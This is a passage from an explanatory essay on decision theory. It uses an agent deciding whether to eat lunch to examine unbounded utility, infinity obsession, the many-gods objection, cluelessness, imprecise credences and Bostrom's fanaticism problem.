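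| Game, first heads on flip n | 10^-20/2^n | 2^n + 1 | 2^n | 1 |

The relative expectation of eating over fasting is 1. The god's game drops out of the comparison even though its expected utility is infinite, so the agent can decide by considering only the apple, as Freeman wanted. The Pasadena game would drop out in the same way if the god ran that instead. Both results hold only if the god doesn't care what the agent has for lunch.

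Suppose instead that the agent has a credence of 10^-20 in each of two gods. One runs a St Petersburg game only for those who eat, and the other only for those who fast.

| State | Probability | Eat | Fast | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither god exists | 1 - 2 × 10^-20 | 1 | 0 | 1 - 2 × 10^-20 |
| God of eating, first heads on flip n | 10^-20/2^n | 2^n + 1 | 0 | 10^-20 × (1 + 1/2^n) |
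| God of fasting, first heads on flip n | 10^-20/2^n | 1 | 2^n | -10^-20 × (1 - 1/2^n) |

The sum now contains infinitely many terms close to 10^-20 and infinitely many close to -10^-20. If the agent pairs the two gods' terms flip by flip, the total is exactly 1 and it should eat. If it adds two positive terms for every negative one, eating is infinitely better, and if it adds two negative terms for every positive one, fasting is infinitely better. As with the Pasadena game, the theory gives no reason to prefer one order over another, so the relative expectation is undefined.

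Meacham identifies a similar failure when two games use different coins, and he attributes it to matching the options' outcomes by state. He instead arranges each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares them rank by rank. The worst hundredth of the outcomes of eating is compared with the worst hundredth of the outcomes of fasting, and so on up to the best. In the case of the two gods, eating is one unit better at every rank, so it wins by 1. Unlike Colyvan's formula, Meacham's method also applies when an act changes the probabilities of the states, for instance if eating makes one of the gods more likely to appear.

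Meacham's method favors eating lunch, but only because the agent's credences in the two gods are equal. If its credence in the god of fasting were higher by 10^-40, fasting would have an additional 10^-40 chance of a St Petersburg game, and the method would rank fasting as infinitely better.

The method also implies that two options are equally good if they give the same probabilities of the same payoffs. This leads to trouble with St Petersburg games, even though it sounds undeniable. Let Y be one such game, and toss a separate fair coin once. Game X pays 2 if this coin lands heads and twice whatever Y pays if it lands tails. Game Z pays twice whatever Y pays on heads and 2 on tails. X and Z each have a 1/2 chance of paying 2, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8 and so on, exactly like Y, so all three games should be equally good. But however the coins land, either X or Z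 pays 2 and the other pays twice as much as Y, so together they always pay 2 more than twice Y's payoff.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extended an older theory of coherent valuation to unbounded quantities and concluded that a coherent agent can't be indifferent between equivalent gambles of this kind. Meacham thinks the agent should stay indifferent and disputes their assumptions. His method therefore treats X and Z as each as good as Y, even though together they pay two units more than two copies of Y.

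The debate is still open. In *Decision theory unbound*, Goodsell (2024) uses puzzles like these to re-examine the basic principles that connect probability and value, and argues that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. Russell and Isaacs allow infinite payoffs but think preferences that give rise to the St Petersburg paradox are irrational. Their reasons bear on whether utility should be bounded.

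### From recklessness to infinity obsession

When these repairs produce a ranking, the remote payoff usually decides it. Beckstead and Thomas show that this follows from recklessness itself, whatever numbers or formulas the repairs use, and without assuming expected utility theory. They call an agent infinity-obsessed if it prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good for sure.

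Consider three prospects: an apple for sure, a 10^-20 chance of some enormous finite payoff, and a 10^-20 chance of eternal bliss. The argument then goes like this:

1. By recklessness, some finite payoff is large enough to make a 10^-20 chance of it better than the apple.
2. Bliss is better than that payoff. So if the two chances depend on the same event, the chance of bliss turns out at least as well whatever happens, and is therefore at least as good.
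3. So the chance of bliss is better than the apple.

The last step uses transitivity, the principle that if A is at least as good as B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. No step depends on the size of the good or the probability, so the argument still works with a lifetime of excellent meals in place of the apple and 10^-100 in place of 10^-20.

This doesn't settle Hájek's case, where both options have some chance of bliss. For that, Beckstead and Thomas derive a stronger property, generalised infinity obsession. An agent with this property prefers a higher chance of an infinite payoff to a lower one, no matter what finite good comes with the lower chance.

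Suppose fasting gives a 2 × 10^-20 chance of bliss and otherwise nothing, while eating gives a 10^-20 chance of bliss and otherwise a lifetime of excellent meals. We can assume that fasting brings bliss whenever eating does. In those cases the options are equally good. In the other cases, eating brings the meals for certain and fasting brings about a 10^-20 chance of bliss, so an infinity-obsessed agent prefers fasting. Savage's sure-thing principle says that an option is better overall if it is at least as good supposing something is true and better supposing it is false, so fasting is better overall.

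Schlesinger's tie-breaker was an extra rule, but a reckless agent who accepts these fairly modest principles has to follow it in choices like this one. The agent can now choose between eating and fasting. It picks whichever gives the higher chance of bliss, and considers the apple only if the chances are exactly equal. Leaving out infinite payoffs doesn't remove the problem. According to Beckstead and Thomas, a similar argument implies that any chance of a suitable St Petersburg gamble is better than any finite good for sure.

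Beckstead and Thomas think it is unclear how much infinity obsession would change people's ordinary choices, but they say it would greatly change how people justify them. Freeman's complaint about an agent who has to consult the gods before lunch is also about how choices are justified.

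## Do the possible gods cancel each other out?

Even an agent who cares above all about infinite bliss can decide by considering the apple itself if eating and fasting give exactly the same chance of that bliss. The most natural reply to Freeman is that they do, because the possible gods cancel each other out. For every god who forbids eating the apple, one can imagine another who commends it and is equally powerful, generous and improbable.

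Cancellation would solve the problem without changing the agent's unbounded utility, credences or rule for choosing. It would also answer part of Freeman's complaint about reasons, since the apple would determine the choice.

### The many-gods objection

Critics of Pascal's wager have long used rival gods against it. In the eighteenth century Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way as Pascal. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Duncan 2018) restates this objection in terms of expected utility. Suppose one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims. Both religions then have infinite expected utility, so Pascal's argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It still favours either religion over unbelief, which has only finite expected utility. To defend the unbeliever, critics add a god who saves sceptics and annihilates believers. If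 a person gives this god any positive credence, unbelief has infinite expected utility too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another candidate, a "perverse" god proposed by Martin in 1983, who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. It adds that the reward could instead come from a supreme pleasure machine. TheCollector's *Is It Rational to Believe in God?* recounts Saka's example of a "Sidewalk god" who rewards people for stepping on every third crack in the pavement, which is at least as trivial as eating a snack.

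In Reasonable Faith's *Pascal’s Wager the Many Gods Objection*, William Lane Craig replies that gods such as Odin and Zeus are so improbable that people can safely ignore them. If that were reason enough, people could ignore Freeman's gods too, without needing rival gods to cancel them. But an agent with unbounded utility can't ignore a god just because its credence in that god is 10^-20.

So far, adding rival gods has led only to the result Hájek found with a single god, a tie between options with infinite expected utility. Duncan thinks such a tie doesn't help the unbeliever, because a more likely infinite prize is clearly better than a less likely one. He therefore replaces infinity with a finite number large enough to outweigh every worldly good, which makes the probabilities matter again.

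His method applies easily to lunch. Let F be the agent's credence in a god who rewards fasting and E its credence in a god who rewards eating. Both gods offer the same reward, V, and the apple is worth 1. Eating then has an expected utility of 1 + E × V and fasting has F × V, so:

advantage of eating = 1 - (F - E) × V

If F and E are equal, the terms for the gods cancel and the agent should eat. If F is larger, the agent should eat only when F − E is less than 1/V.

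### Why near-equality fails

Suppose the agent has a credence of 10^-20 in the forbidding god, and its credence in the commending god is lower by one part in a million, a difference of 10^-26. If each god offers 10^40 units, this difference gives fasting an expected gain of 10^-26 × 10^40 = 10^14 units, while the apple is worth 1. Fasting therefore still has a far higher expected utility than eating, even though 99.9999% of the two gods' influence cancels out.

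The larger the reward, the closer the credences have to be:

| Reward from each god | Largest excess credence in the forbidding god at which eating is no worse | As a share of a credence of 10^-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^-30 | One part in 10^10 |
| 10^40 | 10^-40 | One part in 10^20 |
| 10^60 | 10^-60 | One part in 10^40 |

If utility has no limit, any fixed difference between an agent's credences in two opposing gods will decide the choice when the reward is large enough. Roughly equal credences would be enough for the gods to cancel out only if utility had a low enough limit.

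The rewards have to match as well. If the agent has exactly the same credence in both gods, but the commending god's reward is smaller by one part in a million, fasting is again ahead by 10^14 units. Adding more gods doesn't make them cancel either. Suppose a thousand pairs of gods each leave an imbalance of 10^14 units, and each imbalance is equally likely to favour eating or fasting. Some of the imbalances will offset each other, but the total will typically be about 25 times the imbalance from one pair.

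Duncan accepts that a slight difference in credence would decide the wager. He grants that scripture gives the Christian god some advantage, because no scripture supports a god who favours sceptics. But he thinks the sceptics' god has a moral advantage, because a god who leaves people without enough evidence and rewards those who therefore withhold belief seems less unjust than one who rewards those who believe anyway. Duncan puts the probability of any god who saves only people with the right beliefs at a small fraction of 1%, and he doubts that anyone can tell whether one such god is 0.001% more probable than another.

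This may be enough to stop Pascal's argument, but it doesn't show that the two gods cancel out. Two coins can differ in weight even if a kitchen scale can't distinguish them. Similarly, if the agent has precise credences in the two gods, those credences may well differ by more than 1/V, even if it has little confidence in its own judgement. The reply to Freeman therefore needs a reason to think that the credences should be exactly equal.

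### Cake or ice cream

Beckstead and Thomas consider a choice between buying cake and buying ice cream. They think it would be irrational to rule out every infinite payoff, since many astrophysicists believe that the universe is infinite, and buying cake might indirectly lead to such a payoff. But so might buying ice cream, and it may be reasonable to give both possibilities the same probability. They acknowledge that under generalised infinity obsession, even a slight difference in probability would be decisive, so treating the two as exactly equal requires a strong principle of indifference. They call this a serious challenge and cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves's defence of such a principle.

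Greaves was answering James Lenman, who argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that people have almost no idea what the total consequences of their acts will be, and that this is a grave problem for judging acts by their consequences. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the worry with a story reported by a priest in Passau. The priest's predecessor at the cathedral had told him that, as a boy, he saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

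Lunch can have consequences like this even if no god is involved. Someone who stops to eat an apple leaves the house a minute later and slightly delays other people on the pavement. Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness* that a delay of a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg, and so which child is born. That child will do countless things that the other child would not have done, and those acts will affect later births.

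Greaves shows that the good and bad effects almost certainly won't balance in the long run. She compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go forwards or backwards. The steps partly cancel, but the walker's expected distance from the start still grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 800 after a million steps. So the total effect of eating an apple will probably be far larger than the pleasure of eating it, and nobody can say whether that total will be good or bad.

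This would matter if the agent had to know what will actually happen, but expected utility depends on its credences. Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. For any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is a precisely matching story in which failing to help her does. The agent has no reason to find either story more plausible, so it should give them equal credence. Together, the two stories then contribute exactly zero to the difference in expected utility between helping and not helping, even though one of them might come true.

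### Can indifference be a rule?

Greaves's argument relies on the principle of indifference. In its general form, this is the principle that an agent should give rival hypotheses equal credence if its evidence favours none of them. For example, someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should have a credence of one half in heads.

Lenman rejected the principle, and many philosophers agree with him because it seems to contradict itself. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives a simple example. A book of unknown colour is either red or not red, and if nothing favours either possibility, each seems to deserve a credence of one half. But the same reasoning gives one half to black and one half to blue, so the credences for the three colours add up to more than one. The credences depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities, and often no division is clearly the right one.

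The same difficulty affects gods. An agent might divide them into those who favour eating and those who favour fasting, and give each group half of its credence. But if it divides its credence equally among gods who favour eating, gods who favour a complete fast and gods who forbid only fruit, two-thirds goes to gods who oppose eating the apple. Nothing about gods in general makes either division the natural one.

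Greaves replies that the paradoxes refute only an unrestricted principle of indifference. Medical researchers often begin with a "flat" prior, which spreads credence evenly over the possibilities before they look at their data, and she argues that a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Nobody has yet said exactly when indifference is legitimate, but she thinks people can recognise some good cases, including her two stories about the old lady. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is less optimistic about defending the principle on its own merits, but thinks that practical rationality depends on it, so abandoning it would mean abandoning all of rationality, not just consequentialism. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that the principle faces serious problems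 besides the well-known ones.

Mogensen discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce that shows how exact equality can be justified. Someone draws a coin with one black side and one grey side from an urn. The agent doesn't know how biased the coin is, but it knows that for every coin in the urn that favours grey, the urn contains another that favours black to the same degree. Because of this symmetry, its credence in grey should be exactly one half, even though the coin could have any bias. The agent can't cancel the gods in the same way, because it doesn't know that for every possible god who forbids the apple there is an equally probable one who commends it to the same degree.

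### Simple and complex cases

Greaves applies indifference only in cases of what she calls simple cluelessness, where every story about the remote effects of one option has a precise counterpart for the other. In complex cluelessness, the agent has some reasons to think that one option will have much better remote effects, some reasons to think that the other will, and no clear way to weigh them.

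Greaves's main example of a complex case is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population. It may increase because the children survive, but the increase may be smaller if parents respond by having fewer babies. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial, and they don't mirror each other as the stories about the old lady do. Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires a credence of one half just because the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

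Lunch might be a simple case if the only relevant gods were ones that somebody had just made up, but actual religions have rules about eating. Muslims fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan, and Jews fast on Yom Kippur. Islam forbids fasting on Eid al-Fitr, the feast that ends Ramadan, and Jewish law generally forbids it on an ordinary Sabbath. So an agent with some credence in these religions has different reasons to eat or fast on different days.

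Pork is a harder case for cancellation than the apple. Judaism and Islam forbid it, and no religion of comparable size requires it. Suppose the agent has a credence of one in a million in a god who rewards avoiding pork with 10^40 units, and half that credence in a god who gives the same reward for eating it. The agent then gives up 5 × 10^33 units in expectation by choosing a ham sandwich. A defender of cancellation could propose a god who planted the scriptures forbidding pork as a test and secretly rewards people for ignoring them. But this god would restore an exact balance only if centuries of religious testimony provided no evidence either way.

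Greaves's definitions support this verdict. She counts an effect as foreseeable if the agent has clear overall reason to think it more likely on one option than on the other, even if it is extremely unlikely on both. If scripture gives an agent even a weak overall reason to expect a reward for avoiding pork, that reward is a foreseeable effect in her sense, and the principle of indifference doesn't cancel it out.

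On an ordinary day, eating or skipping an apple looks more like a complex case. Many religious traditions regard self-denial as pleasing to God. Others teach that food is a gift to enjoy with gratitude, or that people have a duty to care for their bodies. An agent might find these reasons roughly balanced, but they differ in kind, and nothing guarantees that they balance to one part in 10^20.

Even the choice between cake and ice cream may not be a simple case of cancellation. Many Hindu and Jain vegetarians eat dairy products but avoid eggs, which cake usually contains and plenty of ice cream doesn't. An agent with a tiny credence in a god who forbids eggs therefore has a reason to choose ice cream, and swapping the words "cake" and "ice cream" doesn't turn it into a matching reason to choose cake. The safest example would be two identical apples side by side, since any story about taking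 the left one has a counterpart about taking the right one. But nobody needs a theory to choose between identical apples, and Freeman asked about eating an apple or going without.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is more of a problem than she believes. The food examples at least suggest that simple cases are rarer than they look. An agent may think it has no reason to favour either option only because it hasn't thought of one yet, and when enough is at stake, even a very weak reason is enough to decide between them.

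### Can the agent wait for a real reason?

Another reply to Lenman doesn't rely on the principle of indifference. A forum post that shares his title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, gives the example of someone who wonders whether a child they could save will be an ancestor of a future Hitler. According to the post, this is no reason against saving the child unless someone shows that the risk is greater if the child lives than if it dies. The person doesn't have to divide up the possibilities or assign them equal probabilities, because baseless speculation gives them no reason to change their mind.

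This seems a sensible description of how people deliberate, and Freeman would probably welcome it. A hungry person who hears about a god of apples can say that nobody has given them a reason to believe in it, and carry on eating. But the agent in Freeman's argument acts on its credences whether or not anyone has given it a good argument for them, and its low credences in the two gods already reflect the lack of good arguments for either.

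A participant in an online discussion of unbounded utility imagined a similar case, in which somebody wants to do whatever is most likely to satisfy "simulator-gods", beings who might be running our world as a simulation and could grant mathematically enormous amounts of utility. This person admits that the argument is bad, but says that its chance of being right is still greater than one in 3^^^3. The participant answered that we shouldn't worry about 3^^^3 happy people until we have the kind of evidence that we can affect them that we now have that we can affect 10^50 future people.

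The other participant also thought we should be suspicious of claims that any particular act is more likely than another to produce 3^^^3 units of utility. This is close to cancellation, but suspecting that two acts are about equally likely to produce the payoff doesn't make their probabilities equal. With 3^^^3 units at stake, a difference of 10^-100 in probability would be worth more than every lunch in history. The second participant thought that such reasoning supports ordinary behaviour when utilities are large but bounded, and that no argument of this kind works when they are unbounded. The first admitted being much less confused about how to act in real life than about how to justify it formally.

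### Imprecise credences

So far the agent has had an exact credence in each god, and tiny differences between these credences have decided whether it eats. This may be the wrong way to describe its uncertainty. If someone can't tell which god is more probable, there may be nothing in their state of mind that fixes their credences to twenty decimal places.

Greaves and Mogensen both consider imprecise credences, which represent the agent's uncertainty by a set of probability functions. These functions agree on questions the evidence settles and can differ on the rest. In simple cases, every function can assign equal probability to matching stories, so imprecision causes no trouble and the agent eats the apple. In complex cases, the functions may rank the options differently, and the agent needs a rule for choosing between them.

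Mogensen defends the maximality rule as plausible. The rule permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected utility according to every member. Suppose one member's credence in the forbidding god is higher than its credence in the commending god by 10^-26, and another member has these credences reversed. If the reward from either god is 10^40, fasting is better by almost 10^14 units according to the first member, and eating is better by slightly more than 10^14 according to the second. Neither act has the higher expected utility according to both members, so the rule permits both eating and fasting.

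The agent may therefore eat lunch, but it may also skip lunch, even if it is starving and the meal is worth a million units, because a million is still tiny beside 10^14. It could skip every meal until it died without breaking the rule.

Mogensen reaches a similar result about charity. On his view, even someone who wants only to do the most good would be permitted to donate to the Make-A-Wish Foundation instead of the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Saving a life seems clearly better than granting a wish, but someone who cares impartially about everyone also has to consider the long-term future. A change in the risk of human extinction as small as a billionth of a billionth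 of a percentage point could outweigh either benefit, and Mogensen argues that our evidence about such effects is too ambiguous for every member of the committee to favour the malaria charity. He admits he can't prove that credences must spread out this far, and he relies on the intuition that our uncertainty is very deep.

Beckstead and Thomas raise the same worry about infinite payoffs, where imprecision threatens to make almost any option permissible. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, thinks that Mogensen understates our uncertainty. He says that it is hard to compare humanity's future with what aliens might do in its place, and that there may be crucial considerations nobody has thought of yet. If he is right, the committee members should disagree even more, and the maximality rule would exclude even fewer options.

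Other rules for imprecise credences have different problems. Γ-maxmin, for example, chooses the option whose lowest expected utility, across all members, is higher. In the example of the two gods, it recommends the apple, because the worst case for eating is exactly one unit better than the worst case for fasting. But this result still depends on an exact equality, now between the lowest credences in the two gods. If the lowest credence in the commending god fell by just 10^-30, the worst case for eating would be 10^10 units worse and the rule would recommend fasting. Mogensen's main objection to the rule is that rationality surely doesn't require such pessimism.

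Greaves also discusses a stricter rule, which permits an act only if no alternative is better according to any member. This rule would forbid both eating and fasting. Another option is to say it is indeterminate whether either is permissible. She finds this the most promising account of why some choices between charities feel so uncomfortable, but it doesn't help an agent decide whether to eat. She notes that everyday decisions, such as whether to give up caffeine, often have the same structure as the choice between charities. Most people make such decisions without much distress, and she thinks someone paralysed by all of them would have something close to a mental illness.

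The agent could instead return to precise credences and act on its best guess. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, proposes that complex cases are distinctive because credences in them are fragile, so a best guess may change easily. That might be fine for most decisions, but an agent choosing between an apple and 10^40 units could switch from fasting to eating because reading a page of theology moved its credence by 10^-26. This looks very much like the erratic behaviour that Freeman predicted.

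Imprecision may have a better use. The forum post *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that when the probability functions disagree about which of two options has the higher expected value, comparing expected values gives no reason to think either option better. It adds that this settles only what is permissible by that method, not what is permissible in general. A hungry person could then eat the apple for a different kind of reason, that they are hungry. Freeman would like that answer, but an agent who gives it no longer chooses by expected utility alone.

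## Would an agent that pursued only remote payoffs still eat lunch?

Freeman's critic thought the agent could eat lunch and still choose by expected utility alone, because a fed agent has a better chance of winning any payoff, even a remote one. Another commenter asked why Freeman treated lunch as having only finite value, since people might one day become gods and eating lunch makes that more likely.

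A rough calculation shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose the agent works on making humanity's future go well, and success would be worth 10^30 units. It will work 10,000 afternoons, and it thinks its career has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the difference between success and failure. Eating lunch makes one afternoon 1% more productive, which adds a millionth to the career's work. If that chance grows in proportion to the work, lunch raises it by a millionth of one in a thousand, or 10^-9. The expected value of that increase is 10^21 units, compared with 1 unit for the pleasure of eating.

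So the agent eats, even if it still has a credence of 10^-20 in a god who grants 10^30 units of utility for fasting. That possibility gives fasting an expected utility of 10^10, but lunch is now worth 100 billion times as much, so the agent doesn't need a rival god to offset this one.

This reply is more robust than cancellation, which needs two tiny probabilities to be exactly equal. It only needs one to be clearly larger than the other. If the god raises the offer to 10^50 units, fasting has an expected value of 10^30 units and seems better than lunch. But the agent may also have some credence that its work could lead to a payoff of 10^50. Even if it thinks this a million times less likely than the original payoff, lunch raises the chance of it by 10^-15, which is still 100,000 times the credence in the god. However, an agent with unbounded utility has to make this comparison for every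 size of payoff. At some size, a god may be a more likely source of the payoff than the agent's work, in which case the agent should fast.

### Lunch as fuel

Suppose we set the god aside and only the agent's work matters. The agent still values lunch mainly as a means to keep working, and this affects its choices whenever it is unclear whether a meal would help.

| Choice | What the agent believes | Remote reason to eat, or to choose the nicer lunch | Pleasure | Decision |
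|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat or fast | Eating makes the afternoon 1% more productive | 10^21 | 1 | Eat |
| Eat or fast | Fasting is 50.0001% likely to make the afternoon 1% better, and otherwise eating does | -2 × 10^15 | 1 | Fast |
| Nicer or duller lunch | The duller lunch makes the afternoon better by one part in a billion | -10^14 | 1 | Duller lunch |
| Nicer or duller lunch | Both have exactly the same effect on the work | 0 | 1 | Nicer lunch |

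The agent in the second row might have started with no idea whether lunch helps or harms its work, then read one weak study in favour of fasting. If it had started out convinced that lunch helps, it would have needed better evidence to change its mind. In either case, it skips the meal once its credence that fasting is better exceeds one half by more than 5 × 10^-22. Hunger has almost no effect on the decision. Even if the agent were ravenous and the meal were worth a million units, it would still fast at a credence of 50.0001%.

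Many people skip lunch to meet a deadline, and few would say this shows that their values are broken. They usually weigh their hunger against how much the deadline matters. They wouldn't skip lunch for a small enough gain in productivity, whereas the agent would go hungry for a gain too small for anyone to measure.

The agent would choose between two lunches by taste only if they served the remote payoff almost equally well. A defender could reply, probably correctly, that pleasure is useful too, because a good meal raises morale and someone who never enjoys anything may burn out. That might sometimes lead the agent to choose the better restaurant. But the better restaurant usually costs more, and the agent could spend the difference on reducing the risk of human extinction. If the difference is eight dollars, spending it that way is very unlikely to do exactly as much for the remote payoff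 as a slightly better mood.

When endoself gave a version of this reply, Freeman objected that it inflated a trivial choice into a question of personal survival. Judging by the numbers above, the reply doesn't seem to depend on survival, because the payoff is so enormous that 1% of one afternoon is enough to make the choice important.

Still, Freeman's objection exposes a weakness in the reply. A starving agent has a clear reason to eat, because a dead agent can't pursue anything, but nobody doubted that a starving agent should eat. Freeman asked about a slightly hungry agent, and it is much less clear that an apple would help that agent work better. Some people think they concentrate better on an empty stomach.

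### The fanaticism problem

When Freeman asked where the philosophical literature addressed his problem, the critic sent him to a page of *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011). Freeman had glanced at the paper and doubted that it was relevant to an individual deciding what to do. It discusses moral theories that judge acts by the total value of the world, calculated by adding up the value of lives or experiences. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, nothing a human can do seems to change the totals, and these theories imply that feeding the starving is no better than committing genocide.

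Freeman was right that the two problems differ. As Bostrom points out, a person who rejects Pascal's wager can conclude that they don't value heaven infinitely. Someone who thinks the value of a world is the sum of the value of its parts can't say this about a world with infinitely many good lives, because the sum is infinite whatever they prefer.

One of the repairs he considers is the extended decision rule. For each act, the agent takes the probability that the world will contain infinite good and at most finite bad, and subtracts the probability that it will contain infinite bad and at most finite good:

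score of act A = P(infinite good, finite bad | A) - P(infinite bad, finite good | A)

The agent considers only the acts with the highest score. If several tie, it chooses the one with the highest expected value, assuming the world is finite. An apple's own value can therefore affect the choice only when there is a tie. This procedure extends Schlesinger's rule of preferring the most likely route to an infinite prize by also accounting for infinite punishments.

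The rule has what Bostrom calls the fanaticism problem, the moral form of infinity obsession. Suppose an act would raise the probability of an infinite good by less than a trillionth of a percentage point, without affecting the probability of an infinite bad. The rule requires the act even if it is certain to destroy a million human species. Even if nobody ever faces such a choice, the rule also applies to everyday ones, where it would make people almost obsessively concerned with speculation about deities and other sources of infinite value.

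### Empirical stabilizing assumptions

The critic's page describes a possible way out, in which the agent accepts that the remote reasons are decisive, rather than hoping they cancel, and argues that they favour roughly what people should do anyway. Bostrom calls a premise of this kind an empirical stabilizing assumption. It is empirical because it could have been false. A small example is the claim that a fed agent is better placed to win a remote payoff, which would be false if hungry people got more done.

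In his theological example, God holds humanity collectively responsible. If people together reach a certain level of moral merit, as traditionally understood, God gives everyone an infinitely long life in heaven. Otherwise, the world soon ends. An agent who thought this was by far the most likely source of infinite value would have a strong reason to behave decently and encourage others to do the same.

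The naturalistic example, which the critic recommended, replaces God with technology. Our descendants might discover new physics that lets them create infinitely many people, so the agent should try to make it more likely that humanity survives long enough to do this and uses the power well. The argument holds even if such a discovery is extremely improbable, because the agent only has to compare its options. Ending world hunger seems more likely to improve humanity's chances than to harm them, and the opposite seems true of genocide.

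Beckstead and Thomas develop a similar idea using the analogy of a child who does what their mother says. For many children this is also what is best for them, because mothers predictably want their children to do well. Likewise, whatever best promotes humanity's long-term survival and flourishing may serve both finite and infinite aims. It does well by finite standards because the future could contain an enormous number of good lives. It does well by infinite standards because later generations will probably take an interest in infinite payoffs, and a flourishing, long-lasting civilisation will be better at finding them than people are today. It is also hard to think of a realistic way to promote infinite payoffs today without making our descendants more capable in general.

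This argument has some support from work on longtermism, roughly the view that the moral value of present acts depends mainly on their effects on the far future. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that if our acts have any predictable infinite effects, these almost certainly lie in the far future, so the possibility of such effects tends to strengthen the case for longtermism. They also think this possibility creates substantial unsolved problems, so it would be premature to treat the overlap between finite and infinite aims as established.

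Even if the overlap is real, it may not leave the agent free to choose whether to eat lunch. A stabilizing assumption is supposed to keep the agent within the bounds of ordinary morality, which forbids genocide but lets people eat an apple, have soup instead or go without. But unless the remote reasons tie, one of the three is better for humanity's distant future and the agent has to choose it. Bostrom adds that people know so little about infinite payoffs that the extended decision rule might make research into them a top priority. He doesn't think everyone would have to study cosmology, because helping to build a richer, fairer and better educated society would also contribute. But the agent would still have to decide which kind of contribution to make during its lunch hour.

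He also describes an approach on which the apple itself could matter more. In an infinite universe, there may well be infinitely many exact copies of the agent facing the same choice. The agent's decision to eat is good evidence that its copies will eat too, so perhaps it should think of itself as deciding for all of them, with infinitely many apples at stake. This scenario is much more likely than any connection between one apple and the inventions of a distant civilisation, so the far-fetched possibilities lose most of their influence on the decision. A participant in an online discussion of unbounded utility made a similar point about sandwiches. If one decision could affect 3^^^3 people, there could also be 3^^^3 people in ordinary situations making similar decisions about lunch.

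An agent that reasoned this way could eat the apple because apples are good to eat, which is close to what Freeman wanted. But it would have to count the meals of copies it can't influence, and many decision theorists think an agent should consider only what it causes. It would also need a way to judge whether a universe with infinite value has improved, for example by measuring the average value in each region of space. And as Bostrom acknowledges, the advantage disappears if some infinite payoffs are larger than others. A god could then offer a payoff that outweighs infinitely many apples, and the agent would again have to consider that possibility when deciding whether to eat lunch.

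### Utopia or research

How much finite and infinite aims overlap depends on the agent's circumstances. In Beckstead and Thomas's example "Infinite research vs. utopia", our distant descendants have reached the limits of technological progress. An infinite payoff is in fact impossible, and they are very confident of this but not certain. They can use their vast resources to create an extremely good but finite utopia or to look for a way to achieve an infinite payoff.

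If these people were infinity-obsessed, they would probably spend nearly everything on the research. As it kept failing, they would grow more certain that it always would. But they would stop only if they became completely certain, which might never happen.

A finite prize would eventually let them stop. Suppose utopia is worth 10^40 units, and the chance that the research will succeed starts at one in a million and halves with every century of failure. If success were worth 10^60 units, they should give up once the chance fell below 10^-20, after about 4,700 years. If success is worth an infinite amount, no number of failed centuries is enough. (An agent with unbounded utility but no infinite payoffs might not stop after 4,700 years either, if it could think of a larger finite prize that the research might bring.)

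The researchers in this story would still eat lunch, because hungry researchers make slower progress. But the project could use the food and energy that go to people who can't help with the research, and a remote payoff gives no reason to feed those people unless their welfare helps bring it about. Today it plausibly does, because well-fed children are more likely to become physicists and a society that lets people starve may not last long. A stabilizing assumption can rely on such facts only while they remain true.

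### The right lunch for the wrong reason

Even when the agent does what people ordinarily think it should, its reasons may be strange. Beckstead and Thomas say that for someone obsessed with raising the probability of infinite payoffs, the main reason to prevent climate change would be something like improving the chance that future people find a way to create infinite value. It would matter much less that many generations would be better off in ordinary, finite ways. The main reason to avoid smoking would be that a longer life gives more time for somebody to discover how to provide infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would matter relatively little.

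Freeman's complaint about lunch is of the same kind. One answer is that the complaint concerns the agent's motives and has no bearing on whether the agent chooses well. A shopkeeper who gives honest change only to keep his customers still gives the right change. If the purpose of a theory of choice is to identify the best act, and eating lunch is the best act, then a theory that recommends eating lunch succeeds.

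An agent that pursues only remote payoffs doesn't have to think about them at every meal. Calculating takes time, and an agent that stops to assess the cosmic significance of every apple will get less done, so the best policy for securing remote payoffs may be to eat when hungry without calculating. Bostrom offers a related defence of the extended decision rule. He argues that genocide is wrong because it harms huge numbers of people, leads to war and destroys opportunities for cooperation and friendship, which are reasons anyone can understand. Only the ultimate explanation of why these effects are bad involves infinite value. He thinks it is unreasonable to require that most people already know and accept this explanation, since most have never heard of any systematic ethical theory.

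Endoself described their own life in much this way. They were studying logical uncertainty, which is how to reason about mathematical and logical claims whose truth one hasn't worked out, because they thought this was the best way to help bring about a safe AI. They also considered their personal interest in the problem, but only because they expected to make more progress on something they found interesting. This behavior would look ordinary to an observer.

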